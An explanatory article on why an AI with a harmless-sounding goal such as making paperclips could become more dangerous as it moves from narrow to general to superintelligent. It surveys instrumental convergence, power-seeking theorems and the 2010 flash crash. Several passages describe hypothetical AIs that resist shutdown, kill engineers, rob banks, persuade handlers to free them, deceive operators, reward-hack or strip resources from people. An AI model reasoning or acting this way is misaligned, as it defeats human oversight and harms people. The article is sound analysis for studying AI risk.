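# How the risk from a harmless goal changes between narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

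## What do "benign objective", "narrow AI", "general AI" and "superintelligence" mean?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where it comes up twice, for different purposes. People who study the risks of AI still use it to explain how a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might do enormous damage.

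The first use is to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom later called the general claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The second use is to illustrate an accident, in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, and it converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

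Nobody in Bostrom's story is malicious, and nobody asks for paperclips. In the familiar retelling, the machine's goal comes from a factory owner, whose order it carries out too thoroughly. Both versions involve a benign objective, which is a goal that nobody would call harmful as stated, such as making paperclips or proving a theorem. But the two versions use the word "objective" for different things.

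### Three meanings of "objective"

Suppose a paperclip factory buys an AI system to run its production line, and the manager tells it to keep the warehouse stocked. Engineers cannot easily train a system on that instruction, so they score it on a proxy, something they can measure, such as the number of boxes that pass a scanner each day. The trained system may steer towards a full warehouse, a high count, or something else that happened to accompany a high count during training. An outcome is the system's final goal if the system steers towards it for its own sake in many different circumstances.

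This can go wrong in two ways. First, a system can score well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose, which is usually called reward hacking. Boxes might pass the scanner half empty, or go round twice, and the count would rise while the warehouse stayed bare. The second failure is harder to see, because a system with a perfect score may be pursuing a different goal that the score never distinguished from a full warehouse. The difference will show only when conditions change. The instruction, the proxy and the final goal may all sound equally innocent.

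Bostrom says little about the proxy in his paper. The programmers he describes specify the machine's motivations, and he recommends building a superintelligence with an explicit, clearly identified top goal. Developers train current systems instead, and cannot look up the goal in the code. Bostrom concedes that human beings, with their competing drives, might have no top goal, and the same could be true of a trained model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a looser word, "propensities", for what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. That word is arguably safer for present systems, but the theoretical argument about paperclips needs the stricter vocabulary.

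A final goal is something pursued for its own sake, as when a man plays the piano every evening because he loves playing. An instrumental goal is pursued only as a means to something else. A commuter walks to the bus stop to get to work, and would stop going there if the office moved next door. A maximiser always picks the option it expects to score highest, and never reaches a point where it has enough. Most people who need a kettle buy the first decent one, but a maximiser would keep comparing kettles for as long as a better one might turn up. Bostrom's machine is a maximiser because its goal is *as many paperclips as possible*. An order for ten thousand boxes at least appears to have an end. Instrumental convergence is the further thesis that very different final goals favour the same means, such as gaining resources and staying in operation.

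### Narrow, general and superintelligent systems

Narrow AI is competent in only one or a few domains, however good it is in them. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is vastly better than even the most gifted people at nearly everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others.

Bostrom gives two reasons why Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify as a superintelligence. It was smart only within chess, and even there it was not vastly superior to the best humans. No human can now compete with the best chess programs, but they still don't qualify because they are smart only within chess. Bostrom also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual can, but they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect, and they do worse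 than one person in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is the hardest of the three to define. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthony Aguirre uses a much higher standard in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, where "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no human could do. Aguirre also doubts that "human level" exists, because people differ so much and a machine may be far better than them at one task and much worse at the next. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the journalist George Musser writes that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, although generality and level of intelligence are independent. For example,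 a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

The best-known attempt to separate performance from breadth is *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023). The paper reviews nine existing definitions of AGI and proposes a grid, with performance down the side and breadth across the top. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

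| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
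| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

Level 0 covers things that are not AI, such as compilers. Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 "Exceptional" in September 2025. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some tasks and poor at a few others. Morris and colleagues think that this level, a match for skilled people across most cognitive tasks, best fits what earlier writers meant by AGI. It is also the most useful meaning of "general AI". Their top right-hand category requires a system to outperform every human, whereas Bostrom's definition requires it to do so by a vast margin.

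The grid's designers do not list the tasks that make up generality, and they hesitate to say what share of those tasks a system must pass. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected that the grid, which has only two columns, presents generality as a yes-or-no property. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), divides generality into five levels. A yes-or-no division is hard to apply to a factory system that learns to handle scheduling, then purchasing, then contract negotiation, because the system becomes broader at each step and there is no obvious point at which it stops being narrow.

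### Four quantities inside the labels

People who call one AI system "more advanced" than another may mean any of four things. They may mean that it can do a wider range of tasks (breadth) or that it does them better (competence). They may also mean that it can affect more through its tools, permissions, money, machines and the people it talks to (reach), or that it has more freedom to act without a person's approval.

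General AI is by definition broader than narrow AI, but not necessarily more competent at a given task. For example, Stockfish plays chess better than any human, while a Competent AGI could be a mediocre chess player. Superintelligence must be more competent than general AI, and it is also broader, covering practically every field rather than most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues add that a superhuman system might have skills that people lack altogether, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals.

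The grid does not measure reach. One of its stated principles is to judge potential rather than deployment, so a model on a disconnected laboratory computer has the same level as an identical copy running a company. Yet a narrow program that operates a chemical plant's valves can affect more than a general chatbot with no tools. Bostrom argues that competence could lead to reach, because a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer with only a text interface might persuade its handlers to let it out. That is a prediction about superintelligence rather than part of its definition, so one can accept the definition and still doubt the prediction.

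Freedom to act is more contested. Morris and colleagues put it on a separate scale with six levels. At the lowest level, a human does everything. At the next five, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but designers and users still decide which one to adopt. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the grid highly for being explicit about this. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. So does Aguirre's longer essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which attributes both the power and the risk of AGI to the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

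Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what an AI is able to do with what it is permitted to do. An AI needs competence to carry out a month-long project unaided, but someone else decides whether to give it a company account and let it make purchases without approval. Bostrom's remark that a general superintelligence would be capable of independent initiative concerns only ability.

Morris and colleagues nevertheless attach risks to their levels. They expect most of the risk from all narrow systems, and from general systems below the Expert level, to come from what people do with them. They associate extreme risks, including a system that deceives its operators to achieve a badly specified goal, with the top two general levels. They also write that the interface, the task and the user substantially affect risk, which is in slight tension with assigning risks by level. Researchers still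 dispute whether danger depends on a system's level or on what it can affect.

### Where the systems of late 2026 belong

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It lists Astra's scores as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable, unreleased model generated the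 proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

The scores show how uneven the model's abilities are, but they do not determine its row in the grid, because the percentage of a benchmark solved is not a percentile of skilled adults. The scores also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, and accept the awkward consequence that better tools then make a model more "intelligent".

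Researchers call this unevenness "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used the word in February for systems that match experts on many benchmarks but go off course in long projects because of simple errors. The more recent *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The team built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures don't measure typical error rates, but they do show that a system can have an ability and fail to use it consistently.

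Morris and colleagues offer two rules for deciding whether a system like that counts as general AI, and the rules suggest different answers here. Finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform is enough to show that it is *not* an AGI at a given level. To show that it is one, it should pass the great majority of a broad benchmark. On the first rule, the steaming mugs example may be enough to disqualify today's best models. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a similar argument about Astra. He confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. On the second rule, "Competent AGI" is a defensible description, though nobody can confirm it until the benchmark exists. Neither rule makes any of these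 systems a superintelligence, even though they are superhuman in parts of mathematics.

Three of the grid's designers, Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, have since joined Burnell and colleagues in proposing to replace the single level with a profile across ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. This is a lower bar than skilled adults, but a significant weakness in even one faculty would show that the system lacks human generality. When the paper appeared in March 2026, several of the faculties, including learning and attention, still lacked good tests. According to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Legg told the Financial Times in September that it was too early to declare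 AGI, and kept to an earlier forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

AI systems have become more autonomous while specialists still dispute whether any of them has reached AGI. In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and expected fully autonomous AI to become practical at around the level of Virtuoso AGI. Three years later, Brockman singled out Astra's ability to take control of a user's computer, fill in forms and navigate web pages.

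## Why would a more capable system do more harm with the same goal?

The standard answer holds the goal fixed and varies only what the system can do to achieve it. Suppose the system in the paperclip factory is a maximiser whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

1. The goal stays the same as the system improves. It ranks every plan by how many paperclips it expects from that plan.
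2. A more capable system has more plans to choose from. A scheduling program can only reorder the jobs on the production line, whereas a system that can also spend money and negotiate could buy a second line, or outbid other customers for steel.
3. The best plan in the larger set makes more paperclips, and usually does so by using more resources.
4. Anything the goal does not mention counts for nothing. If the extra steel would otherwise have gone to a hospital, the ranking of the plans stays the same.
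5. As the system improves, its best plan is therefore more likely to use up things that people need and the goal leaves out.

Let *P* be the set of plans available to the weaker system, *P′* the larger set available to the more capable one, which contains all of *P*, and *U* the number of paperclips. The maximum of *U* over *P′* is at least as high as the maximum over *P*, because extra options never lower the best achievable score. But this inequality doesn't measure harm to people. The larger set may well include a less harmful plan, such as using a machine that wastes less wire, and a system that found it would make more paperclips while doing less damage. So the argument also depends on the second half of step 3, that better plans usually use more resources, and on the system treating everything except paperclips as worthless.

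### Omohundro's chess robot

At the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in March 2008, a speaker ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. In his own talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be harmful, and would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

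In a later version of the example, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the robot the goal of winning as many chess games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so plans that prevent this score higher. If the engineer keeps trying, killing the engineer scores higher still, and the goal gives no negative weight to murder. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks also raise the score. The robot would also resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

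*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines "drives" as tendencies that will be present in an AI unless something explicitly counteracts them. They include self-improvement, protecting the current goal from modification, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), Omohundro complains that very smart people still argue against the point about self-protection.

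The reasoning assumes that the robot in the example knows that it is a machine, that people can switch it off, and that it could do something about this. Stockfish also plays chess to win, but it doesn't resist being switched off, because it has no representation of the computer, the plug or the engineer. On a faster computer it examines more positions, but it still chooses only among legal moves. A program can therefore become superhuman at chess without gaining any of the dangerous plans in step 2. To form those plans, it would need broader abilities, including some competence in the world outside chess.

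Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim instrumental convergence and stated it more carefully. Some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and an agent can pursue these things without one, as people do when they fill in tax returns to avoid trouble.

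Bostrom expects the thesis to predict more about more intelligent agents, since they are better at recognising what would help them. He also describes cases where it predicts little. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that finds them hard to obtain, cannot turn raw materials into anything useful, or has competitors about as powerful as itself. Even intelligence is not always worth the resources it uses. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

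Better technology removes one of these exceptions by making resources easier to acquire. In Bostrom's extreme case, a superintelligence that could build a self-replicating space probe could gradually colonise much of the observable universe with a single successful launch. The expansion might then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only marginally useful to it.

### Regions, resources and indifference

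Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed the part of the argument about resources mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wanted to test intuitions like AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

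Their model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region and shares out its resources among them. Energy and matter are resources, but so is technology, because possessing it makes new actions available. The agent's total score is the sum of its scores for the final states of the separate regions:

*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ

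The agent always picks a strategy with the highest possible total score. It is *indifferent* to region *i* if *U*ᵢ is constant, meaning nothing that happens there affects the score. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in a region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually produce more energy than it takes to make them.

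Theorem 2 identifies conditions in which an indifferent agent will take resources from a region. Let *u* be the best score that the agent can reach in the other regions without taking anything from region *i*. Suppose that a plan *b* for the other regions needs extra resources, and that a cheap lunch in region *i* can supply them without getting in the way of *b*. Then:

If *U*(*b*) > *u*, every optimal strategy takes resources from region *i*.

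A strategy that takes nothing from region *i* cannot be the best. It scores at most *u* in the other regions, plus a constant for region *i*, while plan *b* combined with the cheap lunch scores more than *u* in the other regions, plus the same constant.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region to a limited degree. Let Δ*u*ᵢ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores that region *i* can contribute. Then, under the same conditions:

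If *U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ, every optimal strategy takes resources from region *i*.

Caring about a region doesn't stop an agent from taking its resources if the agent can gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there. In the theorems, though, "takes resources" means only that the agent performs at least one action in the region that yields something new, such as putting a solar panel on a roof. Whether it strips the region bare depends on how much it can use, which the theorems don't specify.

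### A universe of eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares add a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which the agent does strip regions of their resources. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into a disordered X. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, uses one unit.

Suppose a factory region starts as 0000 and a human region starts as 1111. The agent starts with no energy and scores one point for each 1 in the factory. If it can act only in the factory, it burns two bits for energy and uses that energy to flip the other two. The factory ends as XX11, where X marks a burned bit, for a score of 2. With the same goal but access to both regions, the agent burns all four human bits and uses the energy to flip all four factory bits. The factory ends as 1111, which doubles the score to 4, and the human region ends as XXXX.

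The results for partial access lie in between:

| Human bits the agent can burn | Best factory score | Human bits left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

The score rises only with every second bit because each extra 1 in the factory takes two units of energy. One unit flips the bit, and the other replaces the energy the agent would have got by burning it. Where the last column gives two numbers, burning the odd bit doesn't change the score, so the agent has no reason to burn it or to spare it.

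Suppose the agent also scores *w* for each 1 in the human region. Leaving that region alone gives a total of 2 + 4*w*, and burning all of it gives 4. Burning half gives 3 + 2*w*, which is midway between the other two totals and so never beats both. The agent definitely spares the region only if 2 + 4*w* > 4, so *w* must exceed 1/2. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, with *u* = 2, *U*(*b*) = 4 and Δ*u* = 4*w*. At *w* = 0.49, the agent values a human bit nearly half as much as a factory bit, but still burns all four human bits.

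Better technology can reduce the damage. If the agent learned to extract two units of energy from each human bit, it would need to burn only two bits to fill the factory, half as many as before. But each burned bit would also do more for the agent's goal, so *w* would have to exceed 1 before the agent left the region alone. If the factory had eight 0s to flip instead of four, an agent with a lower *w* would go back to burning all the human bits. Efficiency limits the damage when a goal can be completed, but a maximiser whose goal has no upper limit will use whatever it saves to pursue that goal further.

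The philosopher David Thorstad is unimpressed by these results. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he writes that an agent with no concern for humanity would unsurprisingly treat it badly, just as he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. If an agent does care about humanity, its human designers would presumably choose how much weight it gives to humanity, and could make that weight large. The same theorems would then imply that the agent moves resources *into* the human region.

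A large weight helps only if it is attached to what the people in the region want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that their agent values 1s, while the people may want something else. Suppose they are happy with 1010. However large *w* is, the agent will change that pattern, because it can always burn one of the 0s and use the energy to turn the other into a 1. Thorstad replies, correctly, that the theorems do not show that human preferences are too complicated for a machine to capture. The model takes the goal as given, so it cannot show how hard it would be to specify a good one.

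### What the model assumes

The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is a perfect maximiser, which they say makes it more or less omniscient. They concede that real systems must rely on approximations, and that the model cannot show when a limited system would begin to behave like this. But they say that if a perfect maximiser would find a way to strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximation probably would too, provided it could work out how.

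Because the agent is assumed to know everything relevant already, it cannot become more intelligent. It can become more capable only by gaining more resources, more techniques or more regions to act on. The agent that makes two 1s is as intelligent as the agent that makes four, and they differ only in how much they can affect. The Bit Universe therefore shows how harm can grow with reach. To extend this to intelligence, we must also assume that a more intelligent system would find or create more options for itself.

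The regions also affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, whereas a real factory can poison a river it has no use for. The agent has no opponents, since the human region is a row of bits that cannot defend itself, bargain or alter the agent's goal. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent unplugging it only crudely. The theorems therefore support Omohundro's claim about resources but provide little evidence about whether an agent would resist being switched off.

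A theorem published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues covers shutdown. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward in each, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. They shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and compare how often each first move is best. Moves that keep more options open are best at least as often as moves that close them off, so the best move tends to be one that avoids shutdown.

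In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so the same theorem implies that agents will tend to choose it. If they really would, engineers have an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead realise that Dreamland amounts to being switched off, then the number of options is not a good guide to its behaviour.

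### Trade as an alternative to taking

A system can get resources by trading for them as well as by taking them. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical, because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. J. Storrs Hall had made a similar case in 2007, based on comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce. On this view, instrumental convergence should make capable systems more cooperative.

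Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade, but only while it gains more from trading than from taking. A small addition to the Bit Universe illustrates this. Suppose the people in the human region can generate surplus energy without burning any bits, and offer it to the agent if it leaves them alone. If they offer four units, the agent can fill the factory and gains nothing by burning. An offer of two units gets it a score of only 3, so an agent that places no value on the region does better to refuse and burn everything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect trade while a machine is not much more powerful than the human race as a whole. An agent with an overwhelming advantage could rearrange the human region for its own purposes, and nobody could stop it.

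Bostrom warns that a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might promote human welfare for years because that was the best way to get more digits. If it later predicted that destroying humanity would yield more, its behaviour would change immediately. Its earlier good conduct would have been real, but it would have been no evidence of what the machine would do with more power.

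Physicist Frank Tipler has suggested that a powerful machine would leave people alone because there are so many resources beyond Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a maximiser would take those resources and Earth's too, unless collecting Earth's would use more resources than it gained. That exception seems unlikely to them because each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

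The trade objection is therefore stronger for a system that depends on suppliers, customers and courts, because theft is usually a bad plan for such a system even if its goal gives no weight to honesty. Omohundro notes that laws and enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm, and he recommends similar institutions for machines, as well as cooperative goals. The objection no longer holds when a system does not need other people and they cannot stop it.

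### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would be useful for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would actually pursue it. The third and strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

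The bank example counts against extending the argument to every intelligent agent, but not against applying it to a paperclip maximiser, which by definition has no such scruples. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that an agent's desires are chosen at random. Rationality alone then biases the agent towards, for example, leaving less to chance and keeping the same desires, but such biases are much weaker than a determination to acquire everything.

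*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is the most careful attempt to say what remains of the thesis. Tarsney represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events. From each position in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the simplest sense, one position gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. The agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but its goals are random. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, and it could have any preferences except indifference among all outcomes.

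Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position improves on the other "in every direction", as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. This partly supports the chess robot example. With some idealisation, an agent that survives can either do nothing, which has the same results as its destruction, or do something else, so survival offers at least as many lotteries as destruction.

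Real choices are rarely so clear, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In a version of his example with four outcomes, an agent in position A can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, and values three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, expects 1 from position A and 5/6 from position B, so it chooses A. An agent that is hard to please, and values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, expects 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B, so it chooses B. Which position an agent would find more powerful therefore depends on its goals.

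Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but may have limited predictive value. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, so the difficulty of comparing different kinds of power disappears. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and an agent might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it if it would otherwise have very little influence. The thesis may predict relatively little about what an agent will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for anything close to absolute power, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out other desirable things, such as a quiet private life.

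This result gives some support to the idea that a superintelligence would be dangerous in a way that lesser systems are not, since it would be the most likely to gain near-absolute power. But the result depends on the agent's power relative to everyone else's, so a superintelligence among many equally capable rivals would be in much the same position as an ambitious person today.

Tarsney does not argue that real systems will have random goals, and he leaves open both the orthogonality thesis and how hard it is to give machines the goals people intend. He also does not claim that power must come at someone else's expense. If some friends are ordering a pizza and all of them would accept any topping that one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. But when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, any gain in one agent's power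 must come at least partly from reducing the power of others. A paperclip maximiser that needs steel is in that situation with everyone else who needs it.

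## What can go wrong when a narrow system pursues a benign objective?

A paperclip maximiser competes with people for steel only if it can obtain steel. Suppose the factory gives the same goal, making as many paperclips as possible, to a program that controls only each machine's speed and the length of wire it cuts for each clip. The program receives data from a counter and a few sensors. It has no email account and cannot buy anything.

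An ordinary paperclip takes about 10 centimetres of wire, so a 1,000-metre coil makes 10,000 clips. At 8 centimetres per clip, the same coil makes 12,500. The goal doesn't include whether a clip holds paper, so the program shortens the wire until the machine can no longer bend it into something the counter registers as a clip. It also speeds up the machine until jams lose more clips than the extra speed gains.

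| What the program can vary | The worst it can do | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length | Make flimsy clips that slip off the paper | Quality inspectors or, failing them, customers |
| Machine speed | Wear out the machines, and possibly injure an operator | Operators and the maintenance crew |

An injury would be serious, so factories fit guards and emergency stops that don't depend on the software. The other damage means some repairs and perhaps a few lost customers for the company, and an engineer can reverse it by restoring the old settings.

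If each machine has 20 speeds and 30 wire lengths, the program has 600 combinations to choose from. A better program would find the highest-scoring combination sooner, but it would still be limited to those 600. It could also make worse clips, because a weaker program might never have found the flimsiest clip that passes the counter. Researchers have looked for this effect by varying the capability of small trained agents.

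*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes many factory robots as highly autonomous, but operating strictly within a factory and affecting only the intended outcome, such as the product. "Only" is a little too strong, since machines also wear out, but that damage stays in the factory.

### Why a chess program does not resist being switched off

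Chess programs are far better at their task than any factory scheduler is at scheduling, and they are just as easy to switch off. Stockfish, for example, represents a position by where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few other facts, such as which side may still castle. It lists the legal moves, usually a few dozen, explores the likely replies many moves deep, and scores the resulting positions. It outputs the move with the best score as a string such as "e2e4".

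Stockfish's search gives no score to being switched off, because that is not a board position that legal moves can produce. The software that displays the board can send Stockfish the commands "stop" and "quit", but separate code carries them out, and the search never compares them with continuing to play.

Let *V*(*m*) be the chance of winning after move *m* if nobody interferes, and *q*(*m*) the chance that someone switches the program off after that move. A program that took the switch into account would rank moves by

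[1 − *q*(*m*)] × *V*(*m*)

whereas Stockfish, roughly speaking, uses *V*(*m*) alone. Suppose that the operator gets bored by slow endgames. A quiet move wins 90% of the time but carries a 30% risk of being switched off, for a total of 0.63. A flashier move wins 80% of the time with a 10% risk, for a total of 0.72. Stockfish plays the quiet move. A program with a model of the operator would play the flashy one, and would protect itself slightly without making an illegal move.

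A game-playing program might be able to send commands to the computer's operating system but have no model of how being switched off would affect its games. Nothing would then lead it to favor a command that disabled its off switch. Trial-and-error training could still reinforce that command if the program happened to try it and then won more games.

Omohundro's chess robot has much the same goal as Stockfish but resists being unplugged, so the goal cannot explain why Stockfish is safe to unplug. A developer could change what Stockfish represents and what it can do without changing its goal.

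### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A program with few options can still do a lot of damage if other systems react to what it does. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released in September 2010. According to the report, a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies.

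The company used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones. Its traders set the program to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This was a benign objective, and even a cautious one, since a seller who trades in proportion to volume sells little when the market is quiet. Volume served as a proxy for the market's capacity to absorb the sales. The proxy failed that afternoon:

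1. The program started at 2:32 p.m., when worries about European debt had already made buyers scarce. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts.
2. At about 2:41 they began to sell what they had accumulated. With few other buyers available, they passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
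3. All this trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose.

The program finished its sale in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that also took account of price and time.

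A simplified model shows how the feedback in step 3 works. Let *B* be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, *S* the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, and *k* the number of times each of those contracts changes hands within that minute. In the next minute the program sells

0.09 × (*B* + *kS*)

If each contract changes hands once, sales settle at about 10% of *B*. If each changes hands five times, sales settle at about 16% of *B*, even though no new buyer has arrived. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, sales grow every minute until the order runs out. The real market was much more complicated, but the program had the same flaw. It could not distinguish new demand from the same contracts being resold.

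The collapse spread because traders had linked the markets. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, described in *Crash Cart* (2010) how arbitragers, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the disruption to other venues within minutes. Many firms' automated systems then stopped trading in individual shares, which left almost no buyers for some of them. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but not sales at half price, which fell short of the 60% threshold.

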